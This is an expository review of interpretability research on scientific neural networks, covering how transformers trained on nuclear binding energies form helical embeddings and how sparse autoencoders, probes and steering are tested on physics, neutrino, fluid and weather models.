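Binding energy is a good test case for interpretability methods because it depends on only two whole numbers, the proton number Z and the neutron number N. Z runs from 1 to 118 and N from 0 to 178, so a researcher can map any quantity inside the network on a single grid. Physicists have also studied how binding energy varies with Z and N since the 1930s, and they can explain most of the pattern.

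Physicists also know how much their mass formulas can't explain. *The DNA of nuclear models* (Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams, 2025) gives an RMS error of about 3.0 MeV for the standard five-term formula and 0.28 MeV for WS4, the most accurate conventional model. Calculations of how heavy elements form in space need errors below 0.1 MeV, according to *NuCLR* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2023). The network in that paper reached 0.13 MeV on nuclei outside its training data, so it must capture much that the five-term formula leaves out.

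### The liquid-drop formula and the shell correction

The standard formula treats the nucleus as a drop of dense fluid:

E_B = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

Here A = N + Z is the total number of protons and neutrons, and physicists fit the coefficients to measured masses. The table gives the reason for each term and its value for lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. The values use typical textbook coefficients (15.8, 18.3, 0.714 and 23.2 MeV, with 12/√A for pairing).

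| Term | Reason | Lead-208 (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | The nuclear force has a short range, so each particle binds only to its neighbours and the energy grows with A | +3,286.4 |
| Surface | Particles at the surface have fewer neighbours | −642.4 |
| Coulomb | Protons repel each other electrically | −800.4 |
| Asymmetry | Unequal numbers of protons and neutrons push particles into higher energy levels | −215.9 |
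| Pairing | Particles of the same kind bind more strongly in pairs | +0.8 |

The asymmetry and pairing terms both come from the Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids two identical particles from occupying the same quantum state. Protons and neutrons fill separate sets of energy levels, so in a nucleus with many more neutrons than protons, the extra neutrons have to occupy high levels. Two protons with opposite spins can share a level, as can two neutrons. The pairing term is positive when Z and N are both even, negative when both are odd, and zero otherwise.

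The five values add up to 1,628.5 MeV, which is about 8 MeV, or half a percent, less than the measured binding energy of lead-208 (1,636.4 MeV). Protons and neutrons occupy energy levels that come in groups called shells, and a nucleus is unusually stable when its outermost shell is full. This happens at the "magic numbers" 2, 8, 20, 28, 50 and 82 for both protons and neutrons, and at 126 for neutrons. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, so it is more tightly bound than the formula predicts, because the formula treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid without shells.

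Kitouni and colleagues, whose 2024 study is the main test of this kind, describe a simple correction. Let ν_Z and ν_N be the distances from Z and N to their nearest magic numbers. The correction adds two terms to the formula, a_M1 P + a_M2 P², where

P = ν_N ν_Z/(ν_N + ν_Z).

For 60 protons and 90 neutrons, the distances are 10 and 8, so P = 80/18, or about 4.4. If either number is magic, P is zero, so the correction forms blocks on the grid of nuclei with edges at the magic numbers. *How good are the Garvey-Kelson predictions of nuclear masses?* (2009) uses a similar correction, with linear and quadratic terms in the number of particles outside full shells.

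### The network and its data

Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on 3,363 nuclei and up to ten target quantities. These were the binding energy, the charge radius (the size of the region the protons occupy), six energies for particle removal or radioactive decay, and the numbers Z and N. Each network receives three tokens, one for Z, one for N and one for the quantity to predict. As with the bins in the orbital network, each token starts with a random embedding, so the network has to learn the order of the numbers and which are even.

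Kitouni and colleagues fixed the attention so that the network weighs all three tokens equally, partly because this made the embeddings easier to interpret. In modular addition, networks with fixed attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, while those with learned attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. Kitouni and colleagues also found that learned attention gave a qualitatively different solution for nuclei. Their results therefore describe one kind of solution, and networks with learned attention may predict masses differently.

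Some of the 3,363 nuclei have no precise measurement, so the data include estimates that specialists extrapolated from the trend of neighbouring masses. These estimates assume that masses vary smoothly, so training on them could make a network's internal structure look more orderly than training on measurements alone would.

Training on several quantities also makes it easy to overstate a network's accuracy. The energy needed to remove one neutron is S_N(Z, N) = E_B(Z, N) − E_B(Z, N − 1). A network trained on S_N for a nucleus and the binding energy of its neighbour can add the two to get the binding energy of the nucleus. Kitouni and colleagues (2023) therefore also removed the neighbouring separation energies whenever they held out a nucleus. They trained many separate networks, each without 1% of the nuclei, and tested the prediction for every nucleus using a network that had not been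 trained on it.

### Order and parity in the embeddings

Kitouni and colleagues plotted the trained embeddings along their leading principal components. The proton numbers appeared in order along the first component (PC0), and even and odd numbers separated along another. The neutron embeddings showed similar patterns. The researchers defined a measure for each pattern and asked whether it was associated with better predictions.

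Their measure of order is

orderedness = (1/M) Σ 1(E₀ⁱ < E₀ⁱ⁺¹),

where M is the number of embeddings, E₀ⁱ is the position of number i along PC0, and the indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. The sum runs over the M − 1 pairs of neighbouring numbers. A perfectly ordered list scores almost 1 and a random one about 0.5. The direction of a principal component is arbitrary, so a researcher has to flip it if the numbers run backwards.

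The measure of parity compares average distances between embeddings:

R_P = 2d(even, odd) / (d(even, even) + d(odd, odd)).

If parity makes no difference to the embeddings, R_P is about 1. If the embeddings of numbers with opposite parity are on average 6 units apart and those of numbers with the same parity are 4 units apart, R_P is 1.5.

The researchers trained networks on 10% to 90% of the data, in steps of 10 percentage points, with three random seeds at each step. All the networks fitted their training data to within tens of kiloelectronvolts (thousandths of an MeV). Networks with more orderly embeddings and a larger parity split had lower errors on held-out nuclei, but order did not correlate with training error. The two measures therefore help distinguish networks that generalise from those that only memorise.

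This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the amount of training data could explain it. A network trained on 90% of the nuclei has more information about where each number belongs, and its held-out nuclei are easier to predict because most of their neighbours are in the training set. Order and accuracy would both improve even if the network did not use the order. Comparing networks trained on the same amount of data would remove this explanation.

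Orderedness is also weak evidence of which theory a network has learned, because any target that changes smoothly with Z and N encourages the network to put the numbers in order. Parity is more specific, since smoothness alone would not produce it. When the researchers trained networks on one target at a time, parity was most pronounced for separation energies. This makes sense physically, because removing one neutron breaks a pair when N is even but not when N is odd.

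### The helix and its parameters

In the three leading components, the embeddings form a helix around the PC0 axis. To see how the network uses this shape, Kitouni and colleagues moved an embedding across a grid of positions, with its other components held at their average values, and recorded the predicted energy at each point. With N fixed at 100, the prediction rose steadily along PC0, as the volume term requires.

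The next two components carry a finer pattern. For each N, one proton number Z gives the most binding energy per particle, and this energy falls off smoothly on either side. The network therefore needs, for each N, a continuous strip of proton numbers with the most stable one at the peak. Kitouni and colleagues argue that a helix, in effect a stack of circles, is a compact way to provide all these strips.

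They then fitted the helix with the equation

r(t) = R[cos(2πft + φ)u + sin(2πft + φ)v] + Pat + r₀,

where t is the proton or neutron number, R the radius, f the frequency and P the length parameter (unrelated to the P of the shell correction). The vector a points along the axis, u and v are perpendicular to it, and φ and r₀ set the starting angle and position. Changing one parameter at a time and feeding the altered embeddings back into the network had these effects:

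- Making the helix 20% longer or shorter shifted the predicted energy per particle up or down by a roughly constant amount, as a change in the volume coefficient would.
- A 50% increase in radius sharpened the arcs in the plot of energy per particle, and a 50% decrease flattened them. The researchers suggest that the arcs are the parabola (N − Z)² and that the radius sets its coefficient.
- Doubling the frequency produced two arcs where there had been one.

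These interventions do not test a prediction about the size of the effects, and the researchers offer the link between radius and asymmetry only as a hypothesis. They also used a selected part of the embeddings, with N from 40 to 120 and Z from 25 to 80, where a helix of constant radius fits well. In the conclusion, they claim to fully describe the algorithm behind the accurate predictions, but in the appendix they acknowledge that the full picture of how the embeddings produce the output "is not completely clear yet".

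### Why a helix forms

Richardson and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier studies, derived the helix from two terms of the liquid-drop formula, volume and asymmetry. They simplified the network by removing attention and training it only on binding energy. It minimises

L = Σ(E_measured − E_predicted)² + λ(Σz² + Σn² + Σθ²),

where z and n are the entries of the proton and neutron embeddings, θ the network's other weights, and λ a constant. The second part of the sum is a form of weight decay, which penalises large numbers anywhere in the network. The network therefore has to predict well while keeping its embeddings and weights small.

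The volume term explains the axis. It is proportional to A = Z + N, so the network has to add Z and N. It can place each proton number at height βZ and each neutron number at height βN, add the two heights, and multiply by a_V/β. A small β keeps the embeddings small but makes the multiplier large. The penalty applies to both, so it is lowest at a β above zero, and the axis doesn't collapse. To check this, Richardson and colleagues froze the trained network and stretched the first component of both sets of embeddings by a small factor. The volume energy grew by the same factor.

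The asymmetry term explains the winding. It depends on the difference Z − N, which stays the same when both numbers increase by the same amount, so a network can reuse one arrangement all the way along the axis. Suppose it places proton number Z at the angle ωZ around the axis and neutron number N at the angle ωN. The angle between the two points is then ω(Z − N), and the network can calculate its cosine from their coordinates:

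cos(ωZ)cos(ωN) + sin(ωZ)sin(ωN) = cos(ω(Z − N)).

Richardson and colleagues write this with different signs, which is equivalent to reversing one principal component. A matching expression gives the sine. They found that ω is approximately 2π divided by the number of isotopes (nuclei with the same Z but different N), so one turn covers all the isotopes of an element without giving two of them the same angle.

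For example, if an element has 31 isotopes, with d = N − Z running from −15 to 15, then ω = 2π/31, or about 0.203. For small d, 1 − cos(ωd) is close to the parabola ω²d²/2, which has the shape required for the asymmetry term.

| d | 1 − cos(ωd) | ω²d²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.471 | 0.514 |
| 10 | 1.440 | 2.054 |
| 15 | 1.995 | 4.622 |

The cosine alone approximates the parabola well only near the middle of the range. But the cosine and sine together identify every d from −15 to 15, so later layers can recover the right value with a nonlinear function. They also have to divide by A, because the full term is (N − Z)²/A. The derivation explains what information the helix provides and why it takes little capacity to store, but leaves much of this later calculation unexplained.

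The derivation predicts how the asymmetry energy depends on the radius ρ. If the network multiplied coordinates, as in the identity above, the energy would grow with ρ², so doubling the radius would quadruple it. A network without attention has to compute the energy from sums and simple nonlinear functions, as in the pizza algorithm, and the energy then grows in proportion to ρ. Richardson and colleagues rescaled the radius in the frozen network and report that the asymmetry term changed in proportion to ρ. This is a better test than seeing the arcs sharpen, because the term could have changed with ρ² instead. The test would be better still if the paper reported how closely the predictions followed the rule, but it gives only the equation.

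The researchers also trained a network on artificial binding energies, which they generated from the volume and asymmetry terms alone. For every nucleus (Z, N), they included its mirror image (N, Z). This network formed a nearly symmetric double helix, with one strand for protons and one for neutrons. Lines joining each Z to the N of its most stable isotope were parallel. In the network trained on real nuclei, the two strands differ and the lines tilt. The theory also explains this, since protons repel each other and heavy nuclei need extra neutrons to be stable. Shell effects tilt the lines further near magic numbers.

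### What the helix depends on

If the derivation is right, a network trained without weight decay, which penalizes large parameter values, should be much less likely to form a helix. Kitouni and colleagues had already trained such networks. The neutron embeddings consistently formed a continuous curve but no helix across random seeds. The networks' accuracy on held-out nuclei was somewhat comparable to that of networks trained with weight decay.

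The helix therefore results from both nuclear physics and a choice about training. Nuclear physics determines the target, in which neighbouring numbers behave alike and the difference between Z and N matters. Weight decay favours a curve that winds around zero, because the points can then stay close to zero and still be far enough apart to tell from one another. A researcher who expected every successful network to contain a helix would wrongly reject the ones trained without weight decay. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the helix that nuclei have some hidden periodicity, because the helix is an efficient way for the network to store numbers.

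As a second control, Kitouni and colleagues trained a network on the output of the liquid-drop formula instead of measured masses and found a similar helix, cleaner than the one from real data. (A popular summary of the study calls the two helices "structurally identical", a stronger claim than the paper makes.) The formula has no shells, so the helix can't be evidence that a network has discovered shell structure. The control also shows that a network known to have learned the formula can produce a helix, which is a step towards knowing the test's detection rate.

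The control doesn't show that a network with a helix must have learned the formula. Testing that would require networks trained on targets that resemble binding energy but have no asymmetry term, such as an energy that depends only on A. If those networks also formed helices, a helix would indicate little more than smooth data. The networks trained on single targets come close to this test. Charge radius grows smoothly, roughly as A^(1/3), and Kitouni and colleagues saw no helix in networks trained on any single quantity other than binding energy. But only about a third of the nuclei in the mass tables have a measured radius, so a lack of data could also explain the missing helix.

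The 2023 network is harder to explain. Before training it, Kitouni and colleagues subtracted the liquid-drop formula from the binding energies, which removes most of their volume and asymmetry effects. The embeddings still formed spirals, and the final embeddings were similar with or without the subtraction. The network may have learned the asymmetry effect from separation and decay energies, which still carried it. But in the later study, none of these targets produced a helix on its own. The derivation covers networks trained on full binding energies alone, and may not fully explain networks trained on many quantities.

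### Matching late-layer components to terms

The embeddings affect the prediction only after passing through several nonlinear steps. Kitouni and colleagues therefore also studied the last layer before the output. The network computes the binding energy as a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so each of the layer's principal components makes a separate, additive contribution to the prediction. A researcher can plot that contribution across all nuclei and compare it with a similar plot of a term in the theory.

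The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each component and each physical term, and highlighted three matches:

- PC0 increases with both Z and N, like the volume term.
- PC6 is much smaller and alternates with the parity of Z and N, like the pairing term.
- PC4 has a staircase pattern that no liquid-drop term shares but that resembles the shell correction.

They describe these matches as visually compelling and conclude that they have rediscovered the liquid-drop model and found hints of the shell model. They do not report a null comparison, so how strongly each match supports these conclusions depends on how easily it could arise without the theory.

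The volume match is the least informative, because the surface term and many other quantities that grow with A would match PC0 almost as well. The pairing match is more specific, because a smooth component could not reproduce the alternation. But a network this accurate has to represent pairing somewhere, since the textbook pairing term for a nucleus with 100 particles is 1.2 MeV, about nine times the error of the 2023 network. It is still interesting that a single component isolates most of the effect, because the network could have spread it over many.

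The shell match is the most impressive, because the pattern is elaborate and the five-term formula doesn't contain it. A stricter test would be to recalculate the correction with false magic numbers, say 34, 60 and 100, and check whether PC4 matches the true version clearly better than the false ones. Every version would have blocks and edges, and only the positions of the edges would differ. Another check could use the network trained on the formula's output. Its training data contain no shell effects, so any component in it that matched the shell correction would be a false positive.

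Principal component analysis also limits how well components can match terms. Its components are uncorrelated over the data, but the volume, surface and Coulomb terms all grow together, so they would not appear as separate principal components even if a network computed each one separately. This may be why the highlighted matches include only two of the formula's five terms.

Richardson and colleagues found a different division in their simplified network. Its first component consists mostly of the volume term, and the sum of the first two approximates the whole liquid-drop formula, apart from shell effects. The third is roughly linear in Z − N, and they could not fit it well without the Wigner term, a known correction proportional to |Z − N|/A. The fifth overlaps strongly with pairing. Most of the smaller components split approximately into a part that depends on Z and a part that depends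 on N, which they call Jaffe factorisation. Shell effects appear even in the first three components.

The networks differ in their targets and architecture, so there is no reason to expect the same components in the same order. The comparison suggests that "PC4 is the shell term" describes one network and a particular way of analysing it. The sum of the leading components is safer to compare with theory. Richardson and colleagues fitted a formula of the known type, plus one adjustable constant for each Z and each N, to the sum of the first three components. The fit was good, and the constants showed the shell structure near the magic numbers.

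### How much prior knowledge the matches need

Knowledge of nuclear theory influenced these studies well before anyone compared a component with a theoretical term. Richardson and colleagues explain that the group chose to embed Z and N, not A and Z − N, because they expected the magic numbers to stand out. In the 2023 network, the magic numbers stood out early in training as breaks in chains of even numbers. Kitouni and colleagues say the main benefit of subtracting the liquid-drop formula was that this shell structure emerged clearly. The subtraction removes the smooth part of the data and leaves the shell effects as the largest remaining pattern. The researchers did not force the network to learn these effects, but they used one known theory to make another easier to find.

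The interpretation of the spiral has also changed. In 2023, the researchers described each shell as one revolution and called the interpretation ongoing work. By 2025, Richardson and colleagues had connected the length of a turn to the number of isotopes. The two readings are hard to tell apart in the shell between 50 and 82, which contains 32 numbers, because a turn of 31 would look almost the same. They are easier to distinguish in the next neutron shell, which contains 44. Each reading could be right for its own network, because the earlier network also learned separation energies, which depend more on shells. Richardson and colleagues use this difference to explain why the magic numbers don't stand out in their embeddings. Even so, a physicist who already knows about shells, pairing and asymmetry can find a plausible meaning for many different patterns.

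These choices don't make the results wrong. The rescaled radius and the symmetric data set are good evidence because the researchers could calculate what should happen if their interpretation was correct. The component matches are weaker evidence because the researchers picked out the components that resembled a known term. Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that there is no quantitative measure of how interpretable such knowledge is.

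Other researchers avoid the matching problem by building the theory into the network. *Toward the Centennial of Wigner's Supermultiplet Symmetry* (2026) describes a network by Dang and colleagues that predicts the part of the binding energy the liquid-drop formula misses. The prediction is a sum of five quantities from the theory of nuclear symmetries, each multiplied by a coefficient. The network supplies only the coefficients, which vary with Z and N. *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a network built on the same symmetries had an error of 0.412 MeV on nuclei missing from the older mass table used to train it.

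Researchers can read off how much each term contributes to such a prediction, so they don't have to search for the terms afterwards. But finding the terms no longer tests an interpretability method, because the researchers put them there. The contributions also may not be unique. If a coefficient can change freely from one nucleus to the next, a single term could account for the whole remainder in every nucleus where that term isn't zero. How the network divides the energy among the terms then depends on how smoothly its coefficients vary, which is partly a result of training.

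The most recent work on the original kind of network, *Learning Nuclear Structure with AI* (Giacalone, Trifinopoulos and Williams, 2026), goes beyond masses and trains it to predict charge radii and the strength of a transition that indicates how deformed a nucleus is. Sharing one representation across many quantities cut the RMS error for radii from 0.0760 to 0.0147 femtometres (millionths of a nanometre). The network still missed some known effects, including a zigzag in the radii of mercury isotopes and a sudden increase in deformation among zirconium isotopes.

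Giacalone and colleagues say they have not yet established how the correlations behind these predictions arise in the representation. They propose testing whether the geometry of the embeddings can predict where the network will be wrong, beyond what hand-picked features such as the distance to a magic number already predict. Held-out measurements could answer this question without anyone having to recognise a physical term in a plot.

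## Searching for known physical quantities in larger scientific models

Researchers can plot almost everything a nuclear network does, but larger scientific models compute far too much for that. One weather model has a separate activation at each of 40,962 points on the globe. In 2025 and 2026, several groups studied such models with sparse autoencoders, probes and steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction to change the output). They found many features and directions that match known physical quantities. A match shows that a quantity can be read from the activations, but researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses it, and some interventions are much more informative than others.

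### Training a sparse autoencoder and naming its features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. From an activation h, the encoder computes a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder turns this list back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is one entry in the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

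L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zₖ|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength, which encourages the autoencoder to represent each activation with few features. Researchers fix the length of every dictionary entry at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the entries. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

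Training uses no physical labels, so the features come without names. To name them, researchers compare each feature's strength with a physical quantity over many inputs. They use a correlation if the quantity is continuous. If it is a yes-or-no label, such as whether a point lies inside a cyclone, they measure how well the feature's strength separates the two classes. They then pick the best match from hundreds or thousands of features. Null comparisons are essential because, with that many candidates, one could match well by chance.

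### Networks that solve differential equations

*PhysSAE* applies this procedure to physics-informed networks, which take a position x and a time t and return the solution of a differential equation at that point. It describes its test cases as six families of equation, but two are the same convection equation at speeds 1 and 30. The researchers trained three networks for each case and three autoencoders on the last hidden layer of each network, for a total of 54 autoencoders.

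They calculated the physical quantities from separate reference solutions rather than from the networks' outputs. This was sensible because the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so it would correlate with them whatever the network had learned.

The researchers then removed the best-matching features one at a time and measured what share of the domain contained 80% of the resulting change. A smaller share means a more concentrated effect. They did the same with principal components and with a sparse dictionary whose strengths can be negative.

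| Equation | Network's error | Best correlation | Share, autoencoder | Share, principal components | Share, linear dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.5% | 0.890 | 0.165 | 0.700 | 0.278 |
| Burgers | 21% | 0.804 | 0.374 | 0.585 | 0.341 |
| Allen–Cahn | 93% | 0.692 | 0.476 | 0.576 | 0.412 |
| Convection, speed 1 | 27% | 0.872 | 0.366 | 0.546 | 0.423 |
| Convection, speed 30 | 95% | 0.951 | 0.373 | 0.745 | 0.292 |
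| Schrödinger | 12% | 0.920 | 0.179 | 0.406 | 0.312 |

The highest correlation, 0.951, comes from the network with the largest error. The matching quantity is x − 30t, and the true solution stays constant wherever this quantity does. The paper concludes that the network had learned the equation's basic invariant even though it failed to solve the equation. A simpler possible explanation is that the feature just follows time, t, which is one of the network's two inputs. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, x − 30t has a correlation of −0.998 with t alone.

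The removal test is also weaker than it looks. Because the output is a weighted sum of the last layer, removing feature k changes the output at each point by

Δu(x, t) = zₖ(x, t) · c,

where c is the same number everywhere. A map of the effect is therefore a copy of the map of the feature's strength. If a feature is active along the path of a moving wave, removing it has to change the output along that path. The test could have found that a feature has no effect at all, but it could not have found an effect in the wrong place.

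The same equation helps explain the autoencoder's advantage over principal components. A feature that is zero over much of the domain has no effect there, whereas a principal component is rarely exactly zero. The linear dictionary is the fairer comparison. Its effect was more concentrated than the autoencoder's in three of the six cases, although the text reports that the autoencoder did best in all six.

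The random controls are harder to interpret. The researchers compared each matching feature with ten random controls of similar average strength, and defined the score so that a negative number means the matching feature has the more concentrated effect. By that definition, the controls had the more concentrated effect in four cases, most clearly in the one with the 0.951 correlation. Yet the researchers count those four cases as successes. Either the sign or the conclusion must be wrong, and in either case the matching features did not outperform the controls every time.

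Between 77 and 141 features were active at a typical point, although each activation has only 128 numbers, so the autoencoder's description is about as long as the original. Different random seeds also produced different dictionaries. When the researchers matched the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity was 0.35, compared with about 0.27 between a random direction and the nearest of 512 others in 128 dimensions.

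### A neutrino model with two outputs

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) reports much stricter tests on PolarBERT, a transformer for the IceCube neutrino detector. IceCube is made of light sensors buried in Antarctic ice. PolarBERT condenses up to 127 pulses of light from one event into a summary of 256 numbers. A small additional network, the direction head, estimates the neutrino's direction from this summary alone, so an intervention on the summary acts on the head's entire input.

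The researchers divided a million simulated events into separate sets for training the autoencoder, checking its reconstructions, finding candidate features, validating them and intervening on them. The autoencoder had 1,024 features, of which 16 were active on average. Its reconstructions were very accurate. Replacing the summary with its reconstruction changed the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when the average summary was used instead.

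A feature counted as validated only if it separated two classes of events in new data and still separated them after the researchers matched the events on number of pulses, total charge, number of reliable pulses and true direction. Most features corresponded to none of the concepts the researchers tried. The strongest correspondence was between one feature and bright, clean events, which have a lot of light and few pulses that the detector flags as less reliable. In random pairs of one bright, clean event and one dim, unreliable event, the feature was stronger for the bright, clean event 91% of the time, and 79% of the time after matching.

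Another feature responded to events dominated by flagged pulses, with scores of 84% before matching and 85% after. The researchers retrained the autoencoder from three other seeds. A counterpart of the bright-clean feature appeared every time and passed the full validation in three of the four autoencoders, but the flagged-pulse feature passed in only one. Adding artificial flagged pulses to the events strengthened the flagged-pulse feature and weakened the bright-clean one.

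The direction head hardly used any of this. Removing the bright-clean feature changed the direction error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for removing unrelated features that were active equally often. Copying the feature's typical values from clean events into unreliable ones had no effect. Removing all 194 features that weaken as the share of flagged pulses rises also had no effect, except in one of the four autoencoders, where the group included a feature essential for reconstruction.

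These results are less surprising given that an event's being clean gives the direction head no information about where the neutrino came from. Some features varied with direction, but none passed the validation. The standard matching on true direction would remove the signal that such features carry, so if the researchers applied it unchanged, no real direction feature could have passed.

One feature that failed validation still affected the direction head's predictions. Setting it to zero raised the error by 15.0° for bright, clean events and 10.9° for dim, clean ones, and raising or lowering it from its natural value made predictions worse. Its average strength rises with total charge, but the rank correlation across individual events is only 0.05. The researchers could not give it a simple physical name. The direction in the summary to which the head's output is most sensitive did not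 match any named concept either.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same summary to predict the direction head's error. It predicts the natural logarithm of one plus the error in degrees, so an increase of 0.31 in its output multiplies one plus the predicted error by about 1.36.

| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
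| Bright-clean feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Flagged-pulse feature | 0.00° | −0.059 |
| 194 features that weaken with flagged pulses | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 features that strengthen with flagged pulses | −0.01° | −0.085 |

The uncertainty head clearly used the features that the direction head ignored, and the changes had the expected signs. This makes the negative result for the direction head more credible, because the same intervention on the same features can evidently detect use. A test of whether a model uses a quantity can therefore give different results for different outputs.

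The new head is also useful for selecting events. The median direction error was 51.3° over all events, 20.2° for the fifth with the highest total charge, and 3.2° for the fifth with the lowest predicted error. But the head receives all 256 numbers rather than the named features, and a simple linear model trained on the same numbers did equally well. Interpreting the model led to the head and helped explain why it works, but wasn't needed to reach this accuracy.

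### Steering simulated flows

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that predicts the next state of a simulated physical system from previous states. Its training data range from ordinary fluids to plasmas and exploding stars. The researchers mainly used shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up into vortices.

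Their method, which does not need an autoencoder, averages the activations of the model's last block over flows with vortices and subtracts the average over smooth flows. Subtracting this difference from the activations during a simulation with vortices made the vortices fade and the flow become smooth. Adding it to the activations of a smooth flow made vortices form, and adding more of it made them stronger. They used the same method to find a direction that blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids and one that made vortices form earlier or later.

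Fear and colleagues recognised that suppressing vortices is weak evidence, because Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next, and an intervention that reduced all changes would leave the smooth starting flow in place. This would not easily explain how an intervention creates vortices. But the researchers do not establish how Walrus creates them. It might add a small disturbance and then simulate its natural growth, follow altered but consistent physics, or just make the output look more like a flow with vortices.

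The steering may well change only how the flow looks, without producing a physically valid flow. For experiments within shear flow, the researchers kept a separate average for every position and time step, so the direction includes a map of where vortices usually appear. They also added it just before the decoder turns activations into a picture of the flow. Researchers could test whether the result is physical by checking whether the steered velocities still satisfy the equations of motion.

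To steer other systems, the researchers averaged the direction over all positions, which removes the map. They report that the averaged directions also steered a heated fluid, a compressible gas and a chemical reaction that forms patterns. This is better evidence for a general representation than the experiments within shear flow. Random directions of the same size would be a useful control.

In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) used MeshGraphNet, a network that predicts flow on a mesh of points, to simulate fluid passing a cylinder. Vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder at regular intervals. A network may predict the right vortices but gradually fall out of step with the real flow, and the researchers wanted to correct the timing without retraining the network.

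For this they looked for pairs of features that follow the same oscillation a quarter of a cycle apart, as A cos(ωt) and A sin(ωt) do. Rotating such a pair by an angle Δ gives

A cos(ωt + Δ) and A sin(ωt + Δ),

which is the same oscillation shifted in time. Multiplying the features by a constant changes the amplitude A but not the timing.

The researchers tried to shift the predicted flow by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. Rotating pairs of autoencoder features removed 26.1% of the squared error between the original and the shifted flow, compared with 16.0% for pairs of principal components and 4.1% for pairs of raw activations. Adding a constant to individual features had no effect, holding them at a constant value increased the error by 494%, and scaling them increased it by 119%. The increase from scaling is odd, because the researchers optimised the scaling factor, and a factor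 of 1 would have left the error unchanged.

The correction was only partial, reducing the typical error from 115% to 99% of the target's typical size. Hu and colleagues also fitted the rotation angles to the target flow and chose other settings on the same test simulation, an approach they acknowledge is suitable only for a proof of concept. The experiment covers only one type of flow and one time shift, but it shows that an intervention has to suit the physics, because static changes failed on the same set of features that was used to form the rotation pairs.

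### Cyclones and sea ice in a weather model

*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) points out that a data-driven weather model can use any relationship in its training data that improves its forecasts, whereas a conventional model uses only the ones its programmers included. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) looked for such relationships in GraphCast, which DeepMind trained on 40 years of reconstructed global weather. They trained their autoencoder on 2.39 billion activations from the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processing layers. The main version had 4,096 features, with 32 active at a time.

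One feature was active in tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins and followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida. Its F1 score was 0.48 when measured against crowdsourced labels, which volunteers and experts might reasonably dispute at the edges of a storm. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cyclone points detected, and a perfect score is 1. The best single number in the raw activation scored 0.01. Only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so 0.48 is far above chance, but the feature still misses many labelled points or responds to many unlabelled ones.

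Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other data. They note that they have shown only a correlation. A feature that responded to polar surface temperatures would follow the ice too, without representing it.

The researchers repeated the autoencoder training on an untrained GraphCast with random weights. The resulting features also had daily and seasonal rhythms, so these rhythms come partly from the weather data and are not evidence of learning. Judged by eye, the trained model's features matched weather patterns much better than the untrained model's, which mostly marked fixed regions. Some of the trained model's features also followed the layout of its internal grid rather than the weather.

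MacMillan and Ouellette worried that the cyclone feature might only detect strong rotation at certain latitudes. To test this, they multiplied its strength by 1 + γ during a forecast and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They report that strengthening the feature intensified the predicted storms and weakening it had the opposite effect. They also checked the altered storms against a conservation law and the balance of forces and found them physically consistent.

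This check addresses the question Fear and colleagues left open about vortices. In a cyclone, the pressure gradient has to balance the forces from the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation. An intervention that only made the winds look stronger would upset that balance. The result still doesn't establish that the feature represents cyclones in particular, because strengthening a more general feature for rotation might also produce a consistent, stronger storm.

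### The same fluid model through an autoencoder

Walrus looks much less orderly in Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (2026). They also studied shear flow, and trained an autoencoder with 22,528 features on the 20th of Walrus's 40 blocks. To choose which features to examine, they added up each feature's strength over the whole flow at every time step and calculated the total's rank correlation with enstrophy, the total squared rotation in the flow.

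The best feature had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy, well above the significance threshold of 0.30 found by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. But about 10% of all features, or more than 2,000, also passed the threshold. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy does not distinguish the features well.

In a two-dimensional flow with no external driving force, friction can only reduce enstrophy, so ranking the time steps by enstrophy puts them in reverse chronological order. A rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy is therefore also a rank correlation of −0.85 with elapsed time, and any feature whose activity steadily grows or fades will score highly. The rate at which enstrophy changes would be a more specific target, but the best correlation with it was 0.50, and the threshold was 0.48.

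The researchers then examined where the features were active, and several promising interpretations broke down:

- One feature was consistently active on the right side of a channel between two layers, but it also marked a diagonal stripe that moved and then faded, so its place in the channel doesn't fully describe it.
- Another stayed near the centre of the flow in one simulation. In a second simulation, a similar pattern appeared in the first snapshot and then vanished.
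- Ten features chosen for their match across all simulations had strikingly similar patterns in two of the simulations at step 15. One of them, for example, marked the same set of columns in both. By the later snapshots, the similarity had gone.
- In a third simulation, even the best-matching features had no coherent pattern.

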